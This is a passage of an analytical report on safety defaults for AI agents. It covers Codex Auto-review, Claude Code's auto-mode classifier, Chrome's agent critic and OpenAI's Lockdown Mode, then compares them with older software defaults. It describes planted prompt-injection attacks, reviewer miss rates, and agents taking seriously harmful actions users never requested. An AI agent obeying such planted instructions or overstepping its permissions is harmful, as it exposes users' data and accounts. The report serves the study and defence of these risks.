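Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can add automatic review to a sandbox. In its default mode, the agent can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access, but it needs approval for anything else (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). With Auto-review, an option OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate agent answers these approval requests instead of the user.

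The post gives an illustrative case based on internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to answer 720 requests.

The sandbox already limited nearly 93% of the actions in this example, so they never depended on the reviewer's judgement. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so a shell command that its classifier wrongly approves normally runs with the user's full access. This is a strong reason to prefer Codex's arrangement, at least for work that fits inside a sandbox.

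In artificial tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. The 99.3% figure covers running malicious code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and tampering, though OpenAI considers most of the additional misses too minor to block. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from real cases, so these results don't show that Auto-review is more accurate.

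Auto-review also approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. OpenAI reasonably presents this as a measure of usability, but people approve nearly everything, including some requests they shouldn't, so a few of Auto-review's refusals may have been correct.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer sees the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages. That gives it more context, but Anthropic's classifier got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic gave it similar material.

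According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation from May, Codex ends its turn after three refusals in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. The documentation also says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee."

### Results from real sessions and planted attacks

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded each session, counting harm as serious if it was on the scale of deleting data from a live business system.

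The comparison favours auto mode, but it covers only sessions that had already been flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The percentages therefore do not measure how often an ordinary session goes wrong. Anthropic also does not report how many sessions it examined.

Users had also chosen their own mode, and some chose manual approval because the work was dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many people do this, manual sessions carry more opportunities for serious harm, and part of the gap is due to the riskier work rather than the approval method. A fair test would assign the mode at random.

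Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May had included a block, which it regards as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could explain that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Someone would have to read the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

Apollo Research, an outside safety company, also tested auto mode, spending two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

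Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how Claude Code and Codex respond to planted instructions. Trajectory ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and mode. The Claude models tested with auto mode were Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded without automatic review | With automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
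| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude Code did better, but the test shows little about auto mode because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. Auto-review made a much larger measurable difference, cutting successful attacks on Codex by more than two thirds.

The test had other limits. The testers used their own connection to the browser, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. They tested the versions available in July, and OpenAI released an update to Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which, if anything, should have made them harder for newer Claude models to resist. The ten repeats of each scenario are also much alike. Counting only the scenarios, no successes in 72 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, even for attacks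 of the same kind, and a real attacker could keep adapting the attacks.

### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a research preview for the Team plan in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, on 24 March 2026 according to Willison's post of the same name. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments then. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in May and became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August.

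By September, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed the isolation needed for auto mode as "None", adding that a sandbox or container would give further protection. Anthropic had some basis for the change, because it had improved the classifier and tested it more thoroughly. But five months earlier it had advised a few volunteers to use isolation, and now it was telling most subscribers that they didn't need it.

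Enterprise customers and people who used Claude through a cloud provider kept manual approval for longer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its editors checked against the product on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, as does Anthropic's documentation from late November. Scripted runs still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

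Users who had set manual approval as their default kept it after the change, and Anthropic asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. The change moved users who had never touched the setting to auto mode and showed them a notice. Some of the users it moved may have been careful reviewers, for whom Anthropic had called auto mode a step back.

On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Anthropic acknowledges that the published tests cover only Claude Code, and their results may not carry over to work such as email, where mistakes are harder to undo.

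Some enthusiastic users of auto mode make an exception for messages. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured it not to approve emails or Slack messages. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own code but checks the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. Both would presumably want to see the reply about the iPad before the agent sent it.

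### A successful retrofit or a transfer of trust?

Auto mode is a successful retrofit in one important respect. Anthropic replaced a control that many people had stopped using properly, and existing users got the new one without configuring anything. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. OpenClaw's fixes often took features away from users, whereas auto mode gave most people more convenience and, on the available evidence, more protection.

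The evidence doesn't yet show whether auto mode reached the people who needed it most, those using bypass mode. Many sessions started in bypass mode before the default changed, and Anthropic has good reason to publish a newer figure if their share has fallen. If it hasn't, auto mode has mainly replaced manual approval, and its safety benefit depends on how carelessly people were approving prompts by hand.

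The change also requires users to trust the vendor much more. They already had to trust Anthropic to write the agent and supply the model. Now they also rely on it to decide which actions are dangerous, how many misses are acceptable and whether a vague request amounts to consent. Anthropic makes both the agent and its reviewer, and it ran or paid for most of the tests.

Users can print the classifier's rules, add their own or return to manual approval, and OpenAI publishes its reviewer's policy and code. Finding out how often either reviewer misses something is much harder for an individual. A sandbox is easier to check because the user can ask the agent to create a file outside the permitted folder and see whether the attempt fails.

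Central control has advantages too. Anthropic increasingly runs the review on its own servers, where it can improve the checks without waiting for users to install an update. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off remotely, and new sessions then start in manual mode.

Automatic review can replace most permission prompts in coding work, but users wouldn't need to trust it as much if it were combined with a sandbox. Codex already combines the two. Anthropic could turn on Claude Code's sandbox by default on Macs, where it needs no extra software, and let users exempt the tools that break.

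## How do browser agents and hosted assistants set their defaults?

A vendor that runs an agent on its own servers can tighten a default for every customer within hours, whereas OpenClaw's fixes reach only the owners who install them. But these agents often work inside accounts where the user has already signed in. A sandbox on the user's laptop can't limit what an agent does in a mailbox on a remote server. If the agent obeys a planted instruction, it can do almost anything in that mailbox that the user could.

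### Which accounts can the agent use at the start?

OpenAI's defaults depend on which of its browsers the user picks. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, a service for paying subscribers, runs on a remote computer and starts signed out of the user's accounts. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it keeps its own cookies and can't use the open tabs, history or saved passwords in the user's own browser. When a task needs an account, ChatGPT pauses and shows a sign-in form. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the password goes directly to the remote browser without being shown to the main model.

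That is close to least privilege on the first day, but the agent's access grows with use. Each sign-in lasts until it expires or the user clears it, and later tasks can use it without a new login. After a few months, the cloud browser may have open sessions for her mail, her electricity company and her accounting software, although today's task needs only one. Hiding the password protects it from theft but doesn't help much if an agent that is already signed in follows an attacker's instructions.

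Signing in has also become easier. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that since 2 December, ChatGPT assistants called dots, which keep working between chats, can use the user's saved logins. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires.

The ChatGPT extension for Chrome takes the opposite approach and works in the user's existing browser profile. OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, *Codex Chrome extension*, gives Gmail, LinkedIn and Salesforce as examples of sites it can use. OpenAI expanded the extension on 15 October. According to Rijo's *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (2026), its Chat mode can read across open tabs, while its Work mode can also click, type and send messages in them. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026) reports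 that the extension had 7 million users four days after the expansion, though that figure doesn't show how many of them let it act.

In June, OpenAI advised users to try the app's built-in browser first for public pages that need no login. That browser keeps its own sign-ins, but OpenAI also says ChatGPT may suggest Chrome when the user already has a session open there. Accepting the suggestion saves the user a login, but it also gives the agent a browser that is signed in to their other accounts.

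Google's agent also runs in the user's own Chrome. Parker (2025) acknowledges in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that an unrestricted agent there could expose data from every site where the user is logged in. Google therefore limits which sites the agent can use for each task.

Perplexity released its browser, Comet, in July 2025, and OpenAI released Atlas that October, according to Forcepoint's *Gartner Recommends Blocking AI Browsers*. OpenAI recommended starting with the Atlas agent's logged-out mode. Comet had no such mode that autumn, though Perplexity may have added one since. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) reports that Atlas users could also decide site by site whether the agent used their logins. A warning in Atlas read, "there is always some risk that attackers could successfully break our safeguards".

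### What does the agent ask before it acts?

OpenAI's products ask users separately for permission for the agent to use a website and for permission to take a particular consequential step. By default, ChatGPT asks for website permission on each new site. OpenAI lists purchases, deletions, changes to account permissions, messages and the sharing of personal information as consequential steps.

The second prompt does more to protect the woman who wants to know which iPad she bought. If she lets the agent into her mail, it can read the whole mailbox, including the advertisement with the hidden instruction, because her permission covers the website rather than one search. But ChatGPT should stop and ask her before it sends anything. The whole task might therefore take two prompts, one for the mail site and one for the reply, which is few enough for her to read both.

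Some confirmations are more dependable than others. Chrome's agent must ask before it opens any site on Google's fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services. Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. Some of these checks rely on a model to recognise consequential steps, and the model can miss one. OpenAI says it designed ChatGPT to ask before actions that are hard to reverse, and warns that its safeguards don't remove every risk.

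Users can reduce or turn off the website prompts. The cloud browser offers "Auto approve", in which ChatGPT reviews the address itself, and "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Users could also set the June version of the extension to stop asking about websites, but ChatGPT still had to ask each time before using browsing history. Anthropic goes further and turns on automatic approval by default in Claude's side panel in Chrome.

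| Agent and date of the evidence | Signed-in accounts at the start | Asks before | Memory and data sharing | Optional protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser, 2026 | None; the user signs in when a task needs it | Each new website; payments, bookings and other commitments | Data handling follows the account's settings | Blocking chosen websites |
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome, June to October 2026 | Those open in the user's Chrome profile | Each new website; each use of browsing history; sensitive actions | Memory and data handling follow the account's settings | Blocking chosen websites, or using a separate browser |
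| ChatGPT dots, December 2026 | None until the user approves a saved login | Signing in with a saved login | The user can review what a dot remembers and whether its work trains models | Limits on which websites a dot may open |
| Google's agent in Chrome, December 2025 | Those open in the user's browser, on sites the task needs | Banking and medical sites; use of saved passwords; purchases and messages | Not covered in Google's security post | None described; the protections come with the agent |

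### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers until they could manage the risks. Gartner warned that "default AI browser settings prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. It worried about planted instructions, stolen logins, and agents that buy the wrong thing because they reason badly.

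Gartner also objected to how much data the browsers share. HotHardware's *Security Experts Issue Urgent Warning To Block All AI Browsers ASAP* quotes the analysts saying that the browsers often send open tabs, browsing history and page content to an AI service in the cloud. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model on a remote server must receive a page to summarise it. The default matters for everything else, such as other tabs and browsing history. Techzine reports that Gartner wanted companies to assess the AI service behind a browser before approving the browser, and to configure the browser centrally.

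Google published its security design for Chrome's agent the same month, and OpenAI announced new protections in February. Neither announcement mentions Gartner, and Google had been preparing its agent since at least September, so the announcements seem to be parallel work rather than replies.

A later change made Gartner's advice harder to follow. MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI announced it would close Atlas and move some of its agent features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer gets updates. A company could keep Atlas out by blocking one unfamiliar program, but the agent now comes as an add-on to a browser that most of its staff probably already use.

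Administrators on OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu plans can set website rules that users can't override. Other organisations have to rely on Chrome's controls for extensions. Digital Matters also reports that OpenAI's website rules don't apply when ChatGPT operates the browser through Computer Use, its feature for controlling desktop programs.

### The security design of Chrome's agent

Google previewed Chrome's agent in September 2025 and planned to release it over the following months, according to *Google details security measures for Chrome’s agentic features*. Parker, a member of Chrome's security team, described the agent's protections on 8 December, before the wider release. They are therefore only partly a retrofit. Google presents them as parts of the agent, so users get them without having to find a setting.

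Suppose the woman asks Chrome's agent to find the iPad receipt in her webmail and answer her brother on a messaging site. A planning model reads the pages and proposes each step. Parker accepts that reading untrusted pages makes this model vulnerable to planted instructions, even though Google trains it against known attacks. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so the advertisement's text can't reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner has to try another, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

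CaMeL, the design that plans before it reads, partly inspired the critic. Chrome's version is more flexible because the planner can react to what is on a page. But it lacks CaMeL's main advantage, because untrusted text can influence the plan and protection then depends on another model detecting that influence.

The other main protection limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. In the full design, the agent can read some sites without acting on them, and can also click and type on others. A separate check, which likewise never sees page content, decides which sites to add. Chrome hides embedded material that comes from unrelated sites, such as banner advertisements. It also restricts any web address the model writes to known public ones, which makes it harder to smuggle out private text inside an address.

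These limits would stop the agent from sending the mailbox's contents to an attacker's website. They wouldn't stop it from forwarding ten emails, because the advertisement and the "forward" button are both part of the mail site, which the task requires. The user would then depend on the critic, on a scanner for planted instructions, and on the confirmation before a message is sent.

Google started with a partial design that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Parker explains that Google needed to see how people's tasks ran into the limits before it could judge the right balance, and that it would adjust them "to reduce unnecessary friction while improving security". Google openly weighed convenience in setting this security default, but kept the control on. A later Google Cloud description of Chrome's "auto browse" feature still includes the critic and the limits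 on sites.

Chrome updates itself, so Google can send improvements to most users quickly. Google also tests the agent continuously with automated attacks and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking through its boundaries. Parker doesn't publish the success rate of the automated attacks, so nobody outside Google can tell how much protection the critic adds to the confirmations.

### Lockdown Mode

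OpenAI added a much stricter control, Lockdown Mode, after its agent was in use. ChatGPT had offered an agent since earlier in 2025, and Atlas launched with an agent mode that October. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the control on 13 February 2026 for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. Personal accounts began receiving it on 4 June, more than seven months after Atlas launched.

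Lockdown Mode doesn't try to recognise planted instructions. It closes the routes by which an agent that obeyed one could send data out, and so removes the external communication from the lethal trifecta. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page as of early December 2026, describes what this costs:

| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
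| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate them |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | No network access |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't fetch files to analyse, but can use those the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the protections; financial and shopping features unavailable |

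When the model reads a stored copy of a page, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so private text can't leak out in a web address, even if the model fails to detect the attack.

Some risks remain in Lockdown Mode. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file can still lead to a wrong answer, and data may leak through apps that stay connected. The mode doesn't limit Codex's network access. Memory also keeps working, and users can turn the protection off for a single chat, so something ChatGPT remembers from a protected chat could presumably come back in an unprotected one.

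Lockdown Mode is off by default on personal accounts. In a managed workspace, an administrator can assign it to chosen members. OpenAI says it is "not necessary for most users" and is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Anyone can receive an advertisement with a hidden instruction, though attackers may well prefer prominent targets. The damage depends on which accounts people have set the agent up to use, not on how prominent they are.

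But OpenAI would have trouble making this mode the default. ChatGPT probably couldn't search the live mailbox of the woman with the iPad question, and it couldn't send the reply. She would have to find the receipt, upload it and write to her brother herself. That fits Durnas's argument that securing an agent defeats its purpose, at least for a mode this strict.

OpenAI gives no usage figures for Lockdown Mode in the announcement or on the help page. Few people will probably turn it on, because it is an optional setting under "Advanced security" and switches off popular features. Some who want it will also have to give up Developer Mode, since Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* notes that turning on either mode turns off the other.

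The February announcement also introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, which may reach more people because they appear next to the risky setting itself. For example, when a programmer gives Codex internet access, the settings screen explains what changes and what could go wrong. The June documentation for the Chrome extension puts the same label on the option to stop asking about websites. The decision is still up to the user, but the label comes close to the warning that CISA and its partners want when a customer moves away from a safe setting.

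### Memory and training

An agent can follow every rule about clicking and sending and still keep more of what it reads than the user expects. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, the campaign group Privacy International drew attention to connectors, which let ChatGPT search a user's mail, calendar and files. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* reports that, with memory on, ChatGPT could combine data from those services with information it already had about the user and store some of it. The setting that lets OpenAI train its models on conversations was on by default for consumers and off for business and education customers. The group argues that it should be off for everyone unless they opt in.

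In its Atlas browser, OpenAI didn't train on the pages people browsed unless they opted in. But if a user already allowed training on her ChatGPT conversations, that permission carried over to Atlas. It then covered any page content she attached to a chat, as well as "browser memories", which were notes about her browsing that informed her chats. In an example from OpenAI, the notes recorded which tea shops a user regularly visited. A user who knew only that her browsing was excluded from training could easily have misjudged what she was sharing.

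Computer History, a newer feature that helps ChatGPT recall what a user did earlier in chosen apps and websites on a Mac, is off by default and requires ChatGPT's memory feature. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* tells users to pause Computer History during communications unless the other people involved have agreed. This advice is sensible, but it protects those people only if the user follows it.

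According to the June documentation for the current ChatGPT extension, OpenAI keeps no separate full record of what the agent does in Chrome, but it does store page text, screenshots and other material that become part of a conversation. The user's ordinary ChatGPT settings apply to this material, so a choice she made years ago for a chatbot may now cover the text of her emails.

### Grok Build and the setting that didn't stop uploads

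In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as cereblab found that Grok Build, a coding agent from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (previously xAI), was copying entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. A repository contains a project's files and usually the history of every change to them. Grok Build runs on the programmer's own computer, but the company's server controlled the uploads.

In the main test described by The Hacker News (2026), a researcher ran Grok Build on a 12-gigabyte repository whose files the model never read. Grok Build sent about 192 kilobytes to the model and 5.1 gigabytes to storage. The researcher had planted a file containing a unique phrase and told the agent not to open it, then recovered the file from the intercepted upload. According to the researcher's analysis, quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*,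 the upload also happened when the agent was told only to reply "OK" and read nothing.

Many programmers would have expected turning off "Improve the model" to stop Grok Build from uploading their repositories, but the uploads continued. The setting controlled only whether the company could train on the data, so it is slightly misleading to say that Grok Build ignored a privacy setting. None of the settings people would normally check controlled whether the repository left the computer. The researcher didn't show that anyone at the company read the code or trained a model on it.

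A coding agent doesn't need to upload the whole repository. In the researcher's comparison, Claude Code and Codex sent the files they opened but no copy of the repository. Uploading a whole folder could also expose more than code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who ran Grok Build in a home folder and reported that it uploaded login keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos.

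The company stopped the uploads within days. On 13 July the researcher ran the same version of the program six more times and saw no uploads, because the server now disabled them. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded, but that it was unclear how many people were affected, whether anyone had looked at the data, and how customers could check that it was gone. Programmers still had to change any passwords in their repositories.

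No OpenClaw fix has spread that fast, but Grok Build's users had no part in the change and can't rely on it lasting. The Hacker News reports that a later version still contained the upload code, which the company could switch back on without an update. SpaceXAI has since published the program's source code, so anyone can see what it can upload, but a setting on the company's server still controls whether it does.

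## Did older software succeed in making its defaults safer later?

Agents are too new for anyone to know how their safer defaults will hold up over a decade, but some older products have a record that long. MongoDB began blocking outside connections by default, and Microsoft tightened the defaults of Office and Windows several times. These changes mostly worked, but several came years late, and many old installations stayed exposed long afterwards.

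### MongoDB

MongoDB is a database that programmers use to store data for websites and apps. Early versions accepted connections from any network and asked for no password. A programmer could run the database on one server and the website on another, and the two would connect without any setup. But anyone on the internet could also read or delete the data unless a firewall blocked them. In an early request in MongoDB's issue tracker, someone called this "a little bit danger default setting" and asked for local access only.

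MongoDB made the change in two stages. From version 2.6, its official packages for the main families of Linux accepted only local connections by default, but according to MongoDB's release notes, all other copies kept the open default until version 3.6. *It's the Data, Stupid!*, published by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, traces the first stage to a complaint from February 2012 that took a little over two years to resolve. In April 2015, a maintenance release of the older 2.4 series still had the open default.

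Shodan counted nearly 30,000 databases without a login in July 2015. Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!* reports at least 35,000 by December, and the most common version among them was 3.0.7, which came out after the first stage. Shodan suspected that people were overriding the new default or upgrading with their old settings files. Another possible explanation is that, between the two stages, anyone who installed version 3.0 without the official package still got an open database.

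Then criminals began deleting the data and demanding bitcoin for its return. Rapid7's *The Ransomware Chronicles* (2017) found about 56,000 MongoDB servers on the internet that January, half of them already held for ransom. In May MongoDB extended the local default to every copy, starting with a test version. Its *Bind to localhost by default* (2017) gives protection from unauthorised access as the reason and doesn't mention the attacks, but the timing suggests that they hastened the change.

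After the change, a MongoDB database on a separate server from its website refused the website's connections. A startup warning explained how to fix this, and one setting reopened the database to every network. But MongoDB still didn't require a password by default, so an owner who changed only that setting was as exposed as before. OpenClaw handled this better in January 2026, when its gateway refused to listen for connections from other machines unless a login was set up.

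In *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, Morag (2026) found more than 200,000 MongoDB servers visible on the internet, about 3,100 of them completely open. The number of open servers was less than a tenth of Shodan's count from late 2015. The new default probably explains much of the drop, though the two counts used different methods, and many owners must have set a password because of the ransom attacks.

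Of the 3,100 open servers, 1,416 had already lost their data to attackers. Some of the remaining exposure comes from people who copy other people's settings. Morag found 763 container images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing them, that configured MongoDB to accept connections from any address. Two of the projects had more than 15,000 downloads each. Anyone who uses such an image and opens its port to the internet gets the old default, even if the image contains a new version of MongoDB.

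### Jupyter and Hadoop

The peer-reviewed study *No Keys to the Kingdom Required* (Karl, Musch and colleagues, 2022) gives a better idea of how much changing a default achieves. It scanned the internet in June 2021 for 18 programs that can let a stranger run code without logging in. One was Jupyter Notebook, a tool for writing and running code in a browser, which had set a random password by default since December 2016. Another was Hadoop, which spreads large computing jobs over many machines and still required no login by default.

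Of the 9,549 Jupyter notebooks the scan could reach, 3.3% let anyone in, compared with 60.2% of the 923 Hadoop systems. The two programs have different users, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but the ages of the vulnerable copies also suggest that it matters. Vulnerable Hadoop systems were spread fairly evenly across old and new releases, while 80% of vulnerable Jupyter notebooks ran very old versions, even though fewer than 5% of all the notebooks did.

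Some Jupyter users resisted the change. Many complained that they could no longer open notebooks they had used for years. One question about this on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow had more than 80,000 views. Its accepted answer calls removing the password "very unsafe" and then explains how to do it.

Karl and colleagues conclude that changing a default is "effective, but slow". They rechecked all 4,221 vulnerable machines every three hours for four weeks. At the end, more than half were still vulnerable, and owners had updated the software on only 2.4%. Most of the machines that stopped being vulnerable had gone offline or behind a firewall.

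### Macros in Office

A macro is a small program inside a document. Businesses use macros to automate work such as a monthly report, and criminals have used them to spread malware since the 1990s. Office's old default blocked macros but showed a button that turned them on, so attackers only had to write a document that persuaded people to click it. The button was a permission prompt, and it failed in much the same way that prompts fail for agents.

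On 7 February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would remove the button for enabling macros in files from the internet (Check Point Research, *The Death of “Please Enable Macros” and What it Means*, 2022). Under the new default, Office blocks macros in files that carry the Mark of the Web, a label Windows attaches to downloads and email attachments. The user can still read the document, but to run its macros she has to open the file's properties and tick a box marked "Unblock". This takes a few seconds but is hard to do by reflex.

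Microsoft's rollout of macro blocking in Office was uneven. Preview users got the block from 12 April 2022, but Microsoft withdrew it in July. ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) quotes a Microsoft manager who attributed the withdrawal to "user feedback" and promised that it was temporary. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, the block reached ordinary subscribers from 27 July and companies on the slowest update schedule in January 2023. Project, the planning program, didn't get it until August 2024. Sophos' *Office macro security* puts the time from the first macro malware to the block at between 20 and 25 years.

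The change broke some templates and add-ins, as well as macros in files on company servers that Windows treated as part of the internet. Microsoft let companies make exceptions by trusting a folder, a website, or every macro digitally signed by a particular publisher. Documents in which a user had already clicked "Enable content" also generally kept working. That spared people a lot of trouble, but it meant that macros they should not have enabled could still run.

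#### How attackers responded

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Only preview users had the block by June, though people often cite the drop as its effect. Attackers seem to have started moving away from macros when Microsoft announced its plans, including one in October 2021 for an older type of Excel macro. Later figures from IBM's X-Force researchers are better evidence of the block's effect. They saw 93% less spam with malicious macros in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after March.

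Attackers switched to other methods. Campaigns that used Windows shortcut files rose by 1,675% from a very low base, and other attackers hid documents inside disk images, where the documents didn't receive the Mark of the Web. In early 2023 several groups turned to OneNote notebooks, until Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside those too. By the end of that year many attackers were using links and PDF files. IBM's researchers think they chose these because so much legitimate email contains links and PDFs that nobody can block them all.

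None of these figures measures how many computers were infected, so we can't tell how much crime the block prevented. It probably made crime harder. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who could once rely on a fixed routine but now experiment constantly and have no method that works reliably for all of them.

### The Windows firewall and User Account Control

Windows XP came out in 2001 with a built-in firewall that was normally off, so games, file sharing and other programs that accept incoming connections worked without any setup. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread between computers through a flaw in Windows networking, without anyone having to click anything. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many people had not installed it.

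A year later, in August 2004, Microsoft turned the firewall on by default in Service Pack 2, a free update. Some games and remote management tools stopped working until the user allowed them through, which she could do by clicking "Unblock" in a Windows prompt. Browsing and email kept working because the user's computer starts those connections.

The firewall's effect is hard to measure because the same update strengthened other parts of Windows and pressed people to turn on automatic updates. Conficker, a later worm, spread from late 2008 through a similar flaw. The firewall's default settings blocked that route, but people who shared files or printers had opened the port the worm needed, so they still depended on the patch.

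User Account Control, introduced with Windows Vista in January 2007, had a much worse reception. Most home users of XP had worked from administrator accounts, so any program they started could change the whole system. This was convenient for software developers, many of whom wrote programs that needed administrator rights for no good reason. Vista ran programs with ordinary rights and asked the user before granting more. Because so many old programs expected administrator rights, users saw frequent prompts.

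In October 2008 Microsoft published usage data showing that people approved about 90% of User Account Control prompts, and it worried that they did so out of habit. That is close to the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. In 2009 Windows 7 reduced the number of prompts by not asking, by default, about many changes that users made to Windows settings. Researchers soon showed that malicious programs could exploit this exemption to gain full rights without a prompt. Microsoft replied that it had never considered User Account Control a security boundary.

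Users may have learned little from the prompts, but their annoyance gave developers a reason to adopt least privilege. Microsoft's data also showed that the number of different programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell by more than three quarters in about a year, as developers rewrote software to run with ordinary rights. The share of sessions with at least one prompt fell from half to a third.

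### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of Windows computers and planned to turn it on by default. Recall takes screenshots every few seconds and lets the user search them later. Researchers who tried early versions found that the text from these screenshots was stored in an ordinary database that any program running under the user's account could read.

On 7 June, eleven days before the planned launch, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless users turned it on, and that they would have to verify their identity with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN before searching. The company then postponed the launch and rebuilt the storage, encrypting the screenshots and processing them in a protected part of the computer's memory. General release began in April 2025, about ten months late.

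Hardly anyone had Recall yet, so no one lost a feature they relied on. The redesign still had gaps. During the preview, testers found that a filter meant to exclude card numbers missed some. In May 2025 the developers of the messaging app Signal blocked Recall from capturing its chats and complained that Microsoft had given them no proper way to opt out. Because the insecure version never reached the public, there is no measured result to compare with the MongoDB or Office figures.

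### What helped the safer defaults succeed

| Change | How it reached users | Who needed the old setting | How to make an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, local access only | Owners had to install a new version | Anyone with a separate database server | One setting, with no password required |
| Office, no macros from the internet | Updates, on several schedules | Some businesses | Unblock one file, or trust a folder, site or publisher |
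| Windows XP, firewall on | A large free update | People who shared files or ran certain games and tools | One click for each program |
| Vista, ordinary rights | A new version of Windows | Users of many older programs | One click, every time |
| Recall, off unless chosen | Before general release | Hardly anyone yet | Turn the feature on |

The five changes differ in too many ways to determine exactly how much each condition contributed, but the number of people who needed the old setting seems to matter most. The firewall and the macro block did not affect most people's daily work, so they had little reason to turn them off. User Account Control interrupted ordinary work, and Microsoft had to weaken it within three years.

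Automatic updates mainly affect how quickly a safer default reaches users. Microsoft could bring the macro block to most subscribers within months of restarting the rollout, whereas Karl and colleagues still found vulnerable notebooks more than four years after Jupyter's change. But an update doesn't help if it keeps the old setting, as may have happened with MongoDB, or if third parties continue to distribute the old setting in their own packages.

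Easy exceptions make a strict default tolerable, but they can also undo its protection. Office handles this best for individual users, because unblocking a file affects only that file and requires deliberate extra steps. MongoDB's setting opened the whole database. Among agent settings, permission to run one command in one folder is a narrow exception like Office's, while bypass mode is a broad one like MongoDB's.

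Recall's default was the easiest to change, since Microsoft changed it before anyone depended on the feature. Outsiders also found the problem in the few weeks between the announcement and the launch, and objected strongly enough to get it changed. Developers of agents can't count on that.

### How far agents resemble these cases

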